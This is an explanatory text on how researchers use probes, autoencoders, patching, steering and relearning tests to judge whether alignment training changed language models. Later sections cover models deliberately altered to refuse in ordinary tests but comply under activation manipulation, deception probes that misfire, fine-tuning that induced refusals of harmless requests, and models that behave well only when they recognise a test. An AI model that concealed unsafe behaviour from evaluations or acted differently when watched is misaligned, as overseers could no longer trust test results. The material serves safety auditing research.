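A simpler method is to record activations for some harmful requests and some harmless ones, then average each set number by number. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction, d. To classify a new activation a, the researcher computes (a − m)·d, where m is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive result means that a is closer to the harmful average. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (1, 2) for harmless requests and (5, 4) for harmful ones. The direction is (4, 2) and the midpoint is (3, 3). Subtracting the midpoint from an activation of (4, 5) gives (1, 2), and 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, so the activation is closer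 to the harmful average.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used distances from two such averages to study safety training. In small models trained on artificial data, safety training moved the activations for safe and unsafe instructions apart, and stronger training methods produced a wider gap. The gap was also wider in the chat versions of two Llama models than in the pretrained versions, especially in later layers.

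Both methods find only a property that the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, looks for recurring patterns without any labels. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, describes the standard design and applies autoencoders to Gemma 3 1B, a small model whose activations at each layer are lists of 1,152 numbers. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths, c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of feature directions, x̂ = Mᵀc. Training minimises

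‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The term with α penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The largest autoencoder in Chopra's experiments has 262,144 features, but only a small fraction are active on any one word. Researchers then name the features by looking at texts that activate them, often with the help of a language model, so a name such as "refusal phrasing" is a hypothesis about what the feature represents.

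### Old probes and new probes

Suppose a gender probe is 95% accurate on a model before debiasing and 55% accurate afterwards. The model may have lost the gender information, or may now encode it in a way the old probe can't detect. To find out, the researcher has to train a new probe on the debiased model's activations.

| Old probe on the debiased model | New probe on the debiased model | Likely explanation |
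|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The information remains in much the same form |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The information remains, but the code has moved |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | This kind of probe can't read the information at this layer |

If the old probe works and the new one doesn't, something probably went wrong in training the new probe, because it could have learned the same weights as the old one.

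An old probe can also fail for a trivial reason. If training adds the same offset k to every activation, every probe score shifts by the same amount, from w·a + b to w·a + b + w·k. The probe may then label everybody male while still ranking women above men. This is a realistic possibility, because preference training made GPT-2 less toxic through small offsets. It therefore helps to check how well the old probe ranks examples, as well as how many it classifies correctly.

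When a new probe fails, the information may still be in another layer, at another word, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

### Gender that survived debiasing

An early failure in debiasing came from relying on a fixed direction. Many older language systems used word embeddings, which give each word a single list of numbers. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the gender bias of a word as its position along the line between "she" and "he":

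bias = word · (he − she)

Their debiasing method removed the gender direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". A later method, GN-GloVe, trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in one number, which users could drop. Both methods greatly reduced bias by this definition.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the rest of each word's embedding still contained gender information after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into two groups without gender labels. After Bolukbasi's debiasing, the groups matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before. For GN-GloVe, the figure was 85.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary embeddings.

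They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original bias of 88.9% of them after Bolukbasi's debiasing and 96.5% with GN-GloVe, compared with over 98% without debiasing.

These methods failed because removing one direction out of hundreds leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The official measure of bias, like an old probe, tested only the removed direction, whereas Gonen and Goldberg trained a new probe. Their percentages are for the most biased words, so they would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary. The experiments also don't show that any system built on these embeddings discriminated, only that it could have.

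Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) also measured behaviour in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to identify people's professions from short biographies. For each profession, they calculated how much more often the model was right about women than about men, and correlated this gap with the percentage of women in the profession. A correlation near 1 means the model's accuracy on women, relative to men, is highest in professions where women are most common.

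The researchers compared several ways of altering the training data. Subsampling discards biographies until each profession has as many women as men, while oversampling repeats some biographies to reach the same balance. Scrubbing removes first names and words such as "she" and "husband". They trained models with ten seeds for each method.

To measure how easily a probe could extract gender, they trained it on growing portions of the data and tested it on the rest. The result is a compression factor. A factor of 4 means that the probe's predictions cut the information needed to record everyone's gender to a quarter. Finally, they froze each model except its classification layer, which turns activations into a choice of profession, and retrained that layer on the original, unbalanced data.

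| Training data | Gender compression | Bias correlation | Bias correlation after retraining the classification layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling was by far the best debiasing method on behavioural measures, but most of the bias returned when Orgad and colleagues retrained the classification layer. They conclude that the debiasing had been superficial. Signs of this could already be seen from probing, because gender was not significantly harder to extract from the subsampled models than from the original ones.

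The evidence is more mixed than this summary suggests. Retraining on unbalanced data teaches the classification layer to use gender again, so the result shows that gender information was available, not that the debiased model was still using it. The scrubbed models also ended up with almost the same correlation as the subsampled ones, although gender was much harder to extract from the scrubbed models. And after retraining, the subsampled models were still far less biased than the original ones by another measure, which compares the true professions of men and women with the same predicted profession (1.32 versus 9.70).

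Extractability tracked behaviour much better in another task, working out which person a pronoun refers to. Compression accounted for 82% of the variation between models in how much better they did on sentences that fit a stereotype than on sentences that defied it. In the profession task, compression accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the bias correlation before retraining and 30% after it. How much researchers can learn about behaviour from a probe therefore depends on the task.

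### Before and after preference training

More recent studies apply the same tools to preference training. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models with six different methods. They then tested how easily a probe could tell which of two answers people or AI judges had preferred. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, and trained the probe to distinguish this difference from its negative. They trained a new probe for each layer of every model, using 10,000 pairs of answers.

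The results for Llama 3.2 3B, at each probe's best-performing layer, show how much can change inside a model while its benchmark score barely changes. MT-Bench is a general test of conversation that a judge model scores out of ten.

| Training method | MT-Bench score | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.33 | 84.4% |
| PPO | 6.23 | 84.7% |
| SimPO | 6.62 | 84.6% |
| DPO | 6.45 | 80.3% |
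| GRPO | 6.36 | 94.6% |
| KTO | 6.31 | 95.8% |
| ORPO | 2.12 | 78.6% |

ORPO badly damaged the model, which the benchmark detected. The other five methods left the benchmark score within 0.3 points of the original, but probe accuracy ranged from 80.3% to 95.8%. DPO and KTO differed by only 0.14 points on the benchmark but by more than 15 percentage points on the probe.

Part of this range may come from the data. The training methods need preferences in different formats, so Sinha and colleagues used several versions of one dataset and tested each probe on examples from the version that matched the training method. Only KTO used its version, which may have contained easier pairs. But DPO and SimPO shared a version and differed by about 4 points, and GRPO and PPO shared another and differed by about 10. These gaps are better evidence that the training methods themselves had different effects.

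A new probe can show that preferences became harder to read after DPO, but not what happened to the features that encoded them. To find out, Sinha and colleagues used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reads activations from the original and trained models together. It gives each feature one direction in the original model and another in the trained one. If the direction in the trained model is much shorter, training has weakened the feature. If it points a different way, training has changed how the model encodes the feature. All six methods kept most features, but DPO rotated many of them, while ORPO weakened many.

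Training a crosscoder to use few features can create some that falsely appear to belong to only one model, according to earlier work that Sinha and colleagues cite. Sinha and colleagues also didn't manipulate the models' internals, so their study can't show that rotated or weakened features caused any change in the models' answers.

### How much activations move under any training

Almost any training changes a model's activations, so a comparison before and after an alignment intervention needs a control training run. In the biography experiment, fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify professions on the original data reduced gender compression, a measure of how readable gender information is, from 10.12 to 4.12. Fine-tuning on data subsampled for balance reduced it to 3.57, and the difference between the two fine-tuned results was not statistically significant. Without the control run, a reader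 could wrongly credit the balanced data with most of the fall of 6.55, although learning to classify professions accounts for 6.00 of it.

When Jain and colleagues studied the weights of small models, they used ordinary instruction training as a control for safety training. Safety training changed a layer mainly by adding outputs in directions that the layer had hardly used before. Instruction training did this much less, so the pattern seems to come from safety training in particular. Their comparison of Llama models had no such control. The chat versions had been trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and either kind of training could have separated the activations for safe and unsafe instructions.

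Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma on safety, mathematics and two other tasks, which provides a rough control. After safety training, activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with those of the original model, where 1 means the same direction. Even at that similarity, two activations of equal length differ by a vector one-fifth as long as either one (√(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2). When Chopra passed both sets of activations through an autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity between their feature strengths was only 0.707.

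Mathematics training gave a similarity of 0.708 at the same layer, which suggests that much of the change after safety training had little to do with safety. The comparison is loose because Chopra measured each copy on inputs from its own task. An old autoencoder, like an old probe, may also no longer fit the new activations, which could account for some of the apparent change. Researchers can check this by measuring how accurately the autoencoder still rebuilds them.

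Chopra also argues that safety training is unusual in affecting early layers more than late ones, since it disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method selects ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts represent only three directions against one, in a single small model. The similarity scores don't support the argument either, because feature strengths at layer 7 stayed slightly closer to the original after safety training (0.898) than after mathematics training (0.894).

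A control training run matters even more when the measured change is tiny. In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's internal directions turn from one layer to the next, which they call torsion. They compared four instruction-tuned models with versions that had also received preference training. Torsion started at about 0.97 to 0.99 and changed by only 0.002 to 0.008. In all four pairs, it changed more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones, which suggests that preference training does more than add refusals. The layer with the largest change ranged from about 14 in Mistral to 29 or 30 in OLMo.

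Saha and colleagues describe their method as "a diagnostic framework, not a causal theory of alignment". They compared a model with itself to check for noise and found differences below 0.0001. This rules out rounding errors, but not the possibility that further training on any data would change torsion by 0.002 to 0.008. A control training run without the preferences would test that.

### What else a probe may have learned

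A probe may also succeed by memorising its training data instead of reading a property that the model represents. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving every word a random label, which stays the same each time the word appears, and training an identical probe to predict these labels. The probe can do this only by memorising which word has which label. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, memorisation could explain most of its success. A simpler probe that scores 92% and 55% is better evidence that the model represents the property, despite its lower accuracy on real labels.

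Orgad and colleagues faced this problem in the pronoun task, where they probed for the stereotypical gender of a small number of professions. They tested the probe on professions that were not in its training data, so memorising the training professions could not raise its score.

Neither precaution detects information that comes straight from the input. Orgad and colleagues found that RoBERTa's gender compression on the biographies was higher with random weights (5.61) than after fine-tuning on the original data (4.12). The random weights had preserved traces of the input, as they had with the film reviews in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. An accurate gender probe therefore doesn't show that training taught the model to represent gender.

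A probe can also learn a property that accompanies the intended one. Gupta and colleagues showed this with two probes that another group had trained to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. That group trained one probe on facts that the model was told to complete honestly or deceptively, and the other on scenes in which the model played a character with a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues tested both probes on harmless examples that resembled deception, in which the model said something false or repeated a lie without trying to mislead anybody.

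The two probes wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of examples as deceptive when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", making counterfactual statements or reciting an actor's lines. They raised false alarms on fewer than 36% of examples when it translated or paraphrased deceptive dialogue, or spoke as an alien visiting Earth. When it answered as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the probe trained on role-play raised false alarms on 96% of examples and the other probe on 4%.

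The recited lines and the translations both came from deceptive dialogue, so the presence of a lie in the text can't fully explain why the probes raised alarms. The probes seem to respond to some mixture of role-play, false statements and the subject of deception. Gupta and colleagues caution that their results concern these two probes, and that other methods or training data might do better.

After honesty training, a deception probe could flag fewer responses even though the model deceives people as often as before. The model might only have become less theatrical. A researcher can check by running the probe before and after training on harmless text that resembles lying, such as recited lines. If flags fall as much on recited lines as on real lies, the drop probably doesn't reflect less deception.

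### Information that a model does not use

Even a perfect probe can't show that the model uses the information it reads. Suppose a hiring model's activations are

a = g·u + q·v

where g is +1 for women and −1 for men, q measures qualifications, and u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. The model decides by computing v·a, which equals q. A probe that computes u·a recovers everyone's gender perfectly, but changing g never changes a decision. If training removed the gender term, the probe would fall to chance and every decision would stay the same.

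A real model may need to keep information that it should ignore in some decisions. For example, it needs a candidate's gender to use the right pronouns in a reference letter. If gender can still be read from the activations after debiasing, it may be there only for such uses.

Orgad and colleagues kept RoBERTa's original weights and trained only a classification layer on top, using data balanced by subsampling. RoBERTa's activations therefore could not change, but the bias correlation was 0.15, lower than in any of the models they had fine-tuned. Training on the balanced data had made the classification layer rely less on gender, and no probe of RoBERTa's activations could have detected this. By contrast, oversampling doubled gender compression but left the bias correlation almost unchanged.

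A loss of readable information is an equally weak explanation for a change in behaviour. Suppose a model starts to accept men and women at the same rate, and a new probe can no longer find gender in its activations. The training may have made the model accept nearly everybody and removed the gender information as a side effect. DPO made preferences harder for a probe to read in Llama, but the MT-Bench score rose slightly, so the model evidently did not need that information in that form to give good answers.

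A successful probe is a good source of hypotheses, because training pushes models to use their capacity well, so information that is easy to read is probably there for a reason. But that reason may be unrelated to the decision in question, and the randomised RoBERTa shows that information can be readable for no reason at all. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that the direction that best predicts a behaviour can differ from the one that best controls it. In the CHIVE experiments, tools for reading activations did not help to predict which prompt edits would change the model's behaviour.

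However, a probe can refute a developer's claim that training has erased gender from a model. If a new probe accurately predicts gender from the model's activations on unseen biographies, the information is still there, whether or not the model uses it. Such claims matter most when other people will adapt the model, because retraining on unbalanced data can bring the remaining information back into use, as the retrained classification layers showed.

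## What can be learned by altering activations or weights?

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe can read, a researcher has to change that information inside the model and check whether the model's decisions change. The main methods are ablation, steering and patching.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what the model can no longer do. Researchers usually set the part's activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. In the biography experiment, ablating 55 features that had nothing to do with profession stopped the classifier from relying on gender, so it must have been using at least some of those features.

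Steering means adding a direction d to the activations h while the model runs:

h ← h + αd

The number α sets how strong the push is and whether it goes towards or away from the concept. Lee and colleagues used steering to check that they had found a direction for toxicity in GPT-2. Subtracting that direction at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, close to the 0.208 that preference training achieved. The two methods worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text by similar amounts.

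Patching means copying activations from one run into another. Suppose a model reads "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and has to complete a sentence about one of the boxes. A researcher saves the activations of one part of the network when the sentence is about Box F, then pastes them into a run where it is about Box Q. If the model now answers "apple" instead of "computer", that part carries information that determines the answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of studying models' internals, gives the main argument for patching over replacing activations with zeros or random noise. The patched part takes only values that it would produce for some real input, whereas zeros or noise may be unlike anything it ever produces.

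### How much of a change a patch recovers

To study an alignment intervention, a researcher can patch activations between two models instead of between two prompts. Both models read the same text, and activations from one part of the new model replace those in the same part of the old one. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) applies this method one layer at a time to a preference-trained model and the original model. The outcome measure is the whole-answer margin, log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer).

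The share of the change that a patch recovers is

share = (m_patched − m_before) / (m_after − m_before)

where each m is an average margin. A share of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a share of 1 means that the old model now has the new model's margin. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio of the same form to measure how much of a model's behaviour a few of its parts can reproduce.

Suppose the margin for refusing harmful requests is 5 nats before the intervention and 8 after it. Patching the new model's activations into one layer of the old model raises the old model's margin to 7.4, which recovers (7.4 − 5)/(8 − 5) = 80% of the change. Patching activations from a control training run into the same layer raises the margin to only 5.3, or 10% of the change. Most of the improvement therefore passes through this layer's activations, and fine-tuning in general accounts for little of it.

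The share of the change that a patch recovers depends on the scale used to measure it. If every prompt had these margins, the old model would fail on 0.67% of prompts, the patched model on 0.06% and the new model on 0.03%. On the failure-rate scale, the patch recovers 96% of the change and the control patch 27%. A researcher who chooses the scale after seeing the results can make them look stronger, so it is better to fix the scale in advance.

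A large share can also be trivial. Replacing all the activations near the end of the network recovers almost everything, whatever happened in earlier layers, because it practically copies the answer. A share of 80% is more informative when it comes from a small part of the network. Shares from different layers can't be added, because each layer's activations include what earlier layers contributed. If the intervention raised the margin only from 5 to 5.2 nats, an error of 0.1 nats would shift the share by 50 percentage points.

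Patching in the other direction, by pasting old activations into the new model, tests whether the new model relies on what changed in that layer. If its margin falls from 8 to about 5.6, the model relies on that change. If the margin stays at 8, some other part of the model can produce the improvement without it.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 12 tasks each. They then copied the activations that a model stores for earlier words and uses to produce later ones, both from the fine-tuned models to the originals and the other way. Fine-tuning a Qwen model to give bad medical advice made 7.2% of its answers misaligned, compared with almost none for the original. When the original used the fine-tuned model's activations, 4.8% of its answers were misaligned, about two-thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate. Habits such as answering in German or refusing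 harmless requests also transferred well, and mostly disappeared when the fine-tuned model used the original's activations. Skills such as extracting records from text mostly did not transfer.

Much of the effect came from a few positions, including the last word-piece of the prompt and formatting markers shared by every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that, for the behaviours that transfer, this kind of fine-tuning may act like steering the model has learned to apply to itself, activating behaviour the original model could already produce. The pattern was weaker when they used a higher learning rate (the size of each update) or updated all the weights.

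When they patched the models trained to parse sentences with the original model's activations throughout, 17% to 41% of the outputs collapsed into repetitive loops. A behaviour can disappear after a patch because the patch broke the model, so researchers need to check that the patched model still writes sensibly.

### When training strengthens an existing mechanism

Even a patch that recovers the whole change doesn't show that the mechanism is new. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which of seven boxes. The original model answered correctly 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic did so 82% of the time.

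The researchers first found a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. It consisted of 72 attention heads, the units that move information between words. When the researchers replaced each of the other heads' outputs with its average, the original model still scored 66%. The arithmetic models scored 72% and 73% with the same 72 heads, nearly nine-tenths of their full accuracy. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero.

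Patching between prompts then showed what information the heads carry. Suppose one prompt asks about the third box, and another, with different objects and labels, asks about the first. When activations from the second prompt are copied into the model's run on the first, the model will name the second prompt's object if they carry that object's name, but the first object in its own prompt if they carry a position. Most of the heads in two of the circuit's four groups carried positions. Each group did the same job in the original and the fine-tuned models.

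Finally, the researchers patched the arithmetic models' activations into the original model for the heads that fetch the object's name. This raised the original model's accuracy to the arithmetic models' level, so the recovered share was about 100%. But these heads already did the same job in the original model. The training made this mechanism work better but did not change it by the standard of dependence, because the answer still depended on the object's position.

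The circuit did seem to gain some components. When the researchers searched for circuits in the arithmetic models separately, they found 175 heads, roughly the original 72 and about a hundred more. The study also covers only one task and one family of models, and arithmetic training is not an alignment intervention. But it shows why a researcher needs to patch both between models, to locate the change, and between prompts, to learn what information that part of the network carries.

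### Reactivating what training suppressed

Lee and colleagues' less toxic GPT-2 is an early example of the opposite problem, in which behaviour changes a lot but its source remains. To test their explanation, they made seven of the remaining toxic components easier to trigger. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's 0.453, and the model predicted ordinary text no worse than before.

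This is strong evidence that the components still worked, and so that preference training had suppressed the toxicity rather than removing its source. It is weaker evidence that the toxic text arose in the same way as before, because the manipulation made the seven components more sensitive than they were in the original model. The same manipulation might also have made the original model more toxic. Applying it to the original model, and to seven unrelated components of the trained model, would show how much of the increase came from reversing the suppression.

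### How quickly a lost ability returns

Researchers can also alter the weights by briefly retraining a model on the behaviour it seems to have lost. If the intervention left the old computation in place and only blocked its effect, the behaviour should return quickly.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested whether old abilities survive fine-tuning in small models. In one experiment, a model learned to count the letter *a* in a string and was then fine-tuned to count only *b*. Retraining it to count *a* restored its performance within 100 to 1,000 steps in most cases, and within about 3,000 in the hardest one. A comparison model that had previously learned only to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count *a*. In some of the fine-tuned models, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored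 much of the ability to count *a*. The researchers see these neurons as a "wrapper" around the old ability.

They also trained models to write children's stories and then to stop including plot twists. Before retraining, two of the six fine-tuned models included a twist in 12% of stories, the same rate as a control model that had never seen stories with twists. After 30 steps of retraining, these two models reached 56% and 44%, while the control reached 31%. After 300 steps, they reached 69% and 81%, and the control reached 44%. The other four models started above the control, at 31% to 69%.

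Almost all of these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each is based on only about 16 stories. If so, the gap between 44% and 31% is a difference of two stories. Training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the text, is better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models reached a lower loss than the control ever did.

The control matters because modern models learn many things quickly. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games but gave them no feedback on moves made in reply to a check. Once they received that feedback, the models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needed, or 3% to 8% counting the steps that prepared them for retraining. The models had already picked up much of the ability from the rest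 of the games, so their fast learning looks like the revival of a suppressed ability even though nobody had ever trained it directly.

Marosi and Antal then compared these models with others that had learned the skill and lost it, for example through deliberate unlearning. Starting from the same level, the models without earlier feedback needed 5 to 20 times as much data. The ratio was 4 to 11 in a similar experiment with chemical formulas, but only 0.8 to 2.7 with a rule of English grammar, so the test doesn't always distinguish a lost skill from one that was never trained.

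A useful measure of suppression is therefore a ratio: the data that a never-trained model needs, divided by the data that the treated model needs. If the treated model regains a behaviour after 50 examples and the never-trained one learns it after 500, the ratio is 10. Several things besides suppression can affect it:

- General ability. More capable models relearn faster, so the two models should predict unrelated text equally well.
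- The starting level. A model that still shows some of the behaviour has less to relearn.
- The retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much relearning to data whose sentence structure resembles the forgotten material. With such data, safety-trained models recovered almost completely within a few steps, while models that had gone through unlearning recovered less.
- The learning rate. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that, with a wide enough search over learning rates, none of the unlearning methods it examined prevented relearning. Slow relearning at one setting therefore doesn't show that an ability is gone.

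A control task can show whether a model needs less data only for the lost behaviour or for any new task. Marosi and Antal scrambled the labels of the chess moves to create a rule that was just as hard to learn from scratch. The same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so they weren't simply quick to learn anything new.

The clearest sign of suppression in these experiments came from resuming ordinary training, still without feedback on replies to check. Within 12 steps, models that had unlearned the skill by one common method put 81% to 91% of their probability on legal replies, counting only legal replies and moves that left the king in danger. In models that had never had the feedback, this share changed by less than 3 percentage points. Twelve steps of this training could hardly have taught the skill, so it must have survived the unlearning.

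### An audit of models that seemed identical

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) showed that manipulating models' internals can reveal differences between them that ordinary tests miss. They altered three small safety-trained models so that each still refused harmful requests in normal use but complied when someone manipulated its activations. They then ran the same tests on the original and altered models. Each cell in the table gives the original model's figure first, then the altered model's.

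| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with plain harmful requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Probe's separation of refusals from harmful answers (maximum 1) | 0.995, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.989, 0.988 |
| Complied after a small, targeted change to activations | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Complied after a random change of the same size | 1%, 0% | 5%, 1% | 12%, 7% |
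| Complied when steered towards harm | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning before 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 17, 5 | 25, 5 |

The altered models looked at least as safe as the originals on plain requests and answered harmless questions about as often. The probe, trained on each original and then left unchanged, did not distinguish the altered models from the originals. Under targeted changes, the altered models complied far more often (p ≤ 3 × 10⁻⁷ for each pair). The random changes rule out the explanation that any disturbance would have had this effect.

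Patching gave similar results. When the originals received activations from the altered models, they complied with 17%, 55% and 43% of harmful requests, in the table's order of models, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% when they received their own. The Latent Vulnerability Score measures how much safety a model loses for a given amount of change to its activations. The altered models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as their originals, though the difference for Qwen was not statistically clear. The altered models also lost their safety sooner than the originals when the harmful fine-tuning data was unrelated to anything used to build them, so they were not just repeating examples they had seen.

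The behavioural match was less complete than the table suggests. On 15 requests wrapped in simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), the altered Llama complied with five and the original with none. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to chance, because the differences for the other models were smaller and went in both directions. But five disagreements are too few for a paired test to reach significance. A harder behavioural test also found a difference, at least for Llama. When the researchers ran an automated search for jailbreaks, it succeeded on 52% of 25 requests with the altered model and 16% with the original (p = 0.004).

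The probe's result is similarly narrow because it read activations from the models' answers, which were ordinary refusals. The main difference was at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. In the middle layers at that position, the altered models' activations were almost as far along a harmful direction as those of openly harmful models, and they moved back towards safety only in the last layers. A probe that read this position might have detected the change, although the researchers needed an openly harmful model to define the direction.

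The researchers also knew which layer to manipulate. In Gemma, of the layers they tested, steering at the strength shown in the table worked only at that one. An auditor without this knowledge would have to search many layers and correct for the number of tests, or rely on the fine-tuning test, which doesn't require choosing a layer.

The audit found little in released models. Jiang and colleagues tested four safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one whose safety training had been undone, on 60 harmful requests. Only one of the four, Qwen2.5-7B, showed a significant difference between targeted and random changes. It complied with 16 requests after a targeted change and 8 after a random one (p = 0.008). With four tests on each of four models, Bonferroni's correction requires a p-value below about 0.003. This result misses that threshold, but the result with a stronger change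 meets it (p = 0.001). The model whose safety training had been undone complied with most requests under either kind of change.

Jiang and colleagues present their altered models as proof that such cases can exist, but don't claim that ordinary training produces them. The weak results for released models support this caution, although four models are too few to show that the problem is rare.

### Can altered activations mislead?

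Critics argue that manipulating a network's internals may put it into states that never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers that always lies within a distance r of zero, and that (r, 0) and (0, r) both occur naturally. Patching the second number of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from zero and so outside the natural range. The researchers found measurable departures from natural activations with three common methods, including one based on sparse autoencoders.

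Some of these departures from the model's normal activations are harmless, because the activations moved in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. The output may then match the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason, or the model may change in ways the experiment doesn't test.

Patching in complete activations from a real input reduces the danger, but doesn't remove it when the activations come from a different model. Jiang and colleagues found that the patched originals still wrote coherently at least 98% of the time, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove the activations were natural for the receiving model. A more direct check is to measure how far the altered activations lie from the model's usual ones, and to test whether the effect persists when the change is small. Grant and colleagues also tested a method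 that penalises unnatural activations while searching for the part of the activations to patch. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, it kept the patched activations closer to the usual ones without making the patches less accurate, but they describe it as only a first step.

Steering may also create the behaviour it is meant to detect. A model pushed hard enough towards compliance may comply even if it was not close to doing so in normal operation. Comparing against random pushes of the same size is a partial safeguard, and pushing the original model in the same direction is a better one. In the audit, the same push made the altered Gemma comply with 96% of requests and the original with none, so the push alone can't explain the result.

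But even this comparison shows only that the altered model can be made to comply. To test whether a model normally uses a direction, a researcher has to remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, models stopped refusing harmful requests, which is evidence that they had been using it. An increase in refusals after adding the direction would be weaker evidence.

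Different mechanisms can also produce the same experimental results. For example, there are two possible explanations for the patch that raised the margin from 5 to 7.4. The old model may have computed a push towards compliance that the new one no longer computes, or the new model may still compute the push, along with an offset that cancels most of it. If the patch copies the combined result, both explanations predict 7.4, and repeating the experiment on more prompts won't help. The researcher has to look for the offset and ablate it, which should move the margin back towards 5 if the new model still computes the push. If it doesn't, there should be no such offset to find.

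Backup mechanisms can make a component that contributes to a behaviour appear irrelevant. Loos and Eberle trained models to reason step by step even when told not to. In Llama, the behaviour appeared if either the stored activations or the weights used to generate the answer came from the fine-tuned model. Replacing only one of them with the original model's version would therefore suggest that it played no part. Replacing them separately and then together shows that either was sufficient.

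### Fragility and normal operation

Two models can use the same mechanism when nobody interferes and still differ in how easily a manipulation makes them misbehave. Suppose both refuse harmful requests because of the same internal variable, one with a margin of 5 nats and the other with 8. A manipulation that lowers the margin by 6 nats makes the first model comply, while the second still refuses.

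Models with different mechanisms can also be equally fragile. A classifier that has stopped using gender may relearn to use it as quickly as one that only suppresses its effect, if gender is easy to read from the activations in both. The chess models acquired the missing skill faster as their general ability improved, so a model can become easier to retrain without any change in how it currently behaves.

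Fragility still matters to a developer who releases a model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model or alter its activations. In the audit, even the unaltered models reached 80% compliance within 25 steps of harmful fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence about why they refused beforehand.

To show that an alignment intervention changed why a model refuses requests, a researcher needs manipulations that stay close to the model's normal operation. For example, suppose the new model is supposed to refuse because it detects harm, and the old one because it detects certain words. The researcher can take two ordinary requests that contain the same suspicious words, one harmful and one harmless, and patch the activations that represent harm from one into the other. The patch should change whether the new model refuses, but not whether the old one does.

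## Could the model be scoring well because it recognises the test?

A model may refuse a harmful request because it recognises the harm or because it recognises that it is being tested. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model says so. If the model's good behaviour depends on this awareness, a safety benchmark overstates how well it behaves with real users. A benchmark can also understate this. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave in a test because it has concluded that nothing real is at stake.

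### Why perfect scores are the most exposed

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at a rate p. If it recognises a share q of the tests, then

measured failure rate = (1 − q) × p

With p = 10% and q = 80%, the measured rate is 2%. If further training raises q to 99% without changing p, the measured rate falls twentyfold to 0.1%, even though the model behaves no better for real users.

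Normally, finding no failures on 520 prompts puts a model's failure rate below 0.57%. But if the model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well whenever it does, its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test could be as high as 57%. A failure would at least show that the model can misbehave, whereas a perfect score is consistent with both a model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

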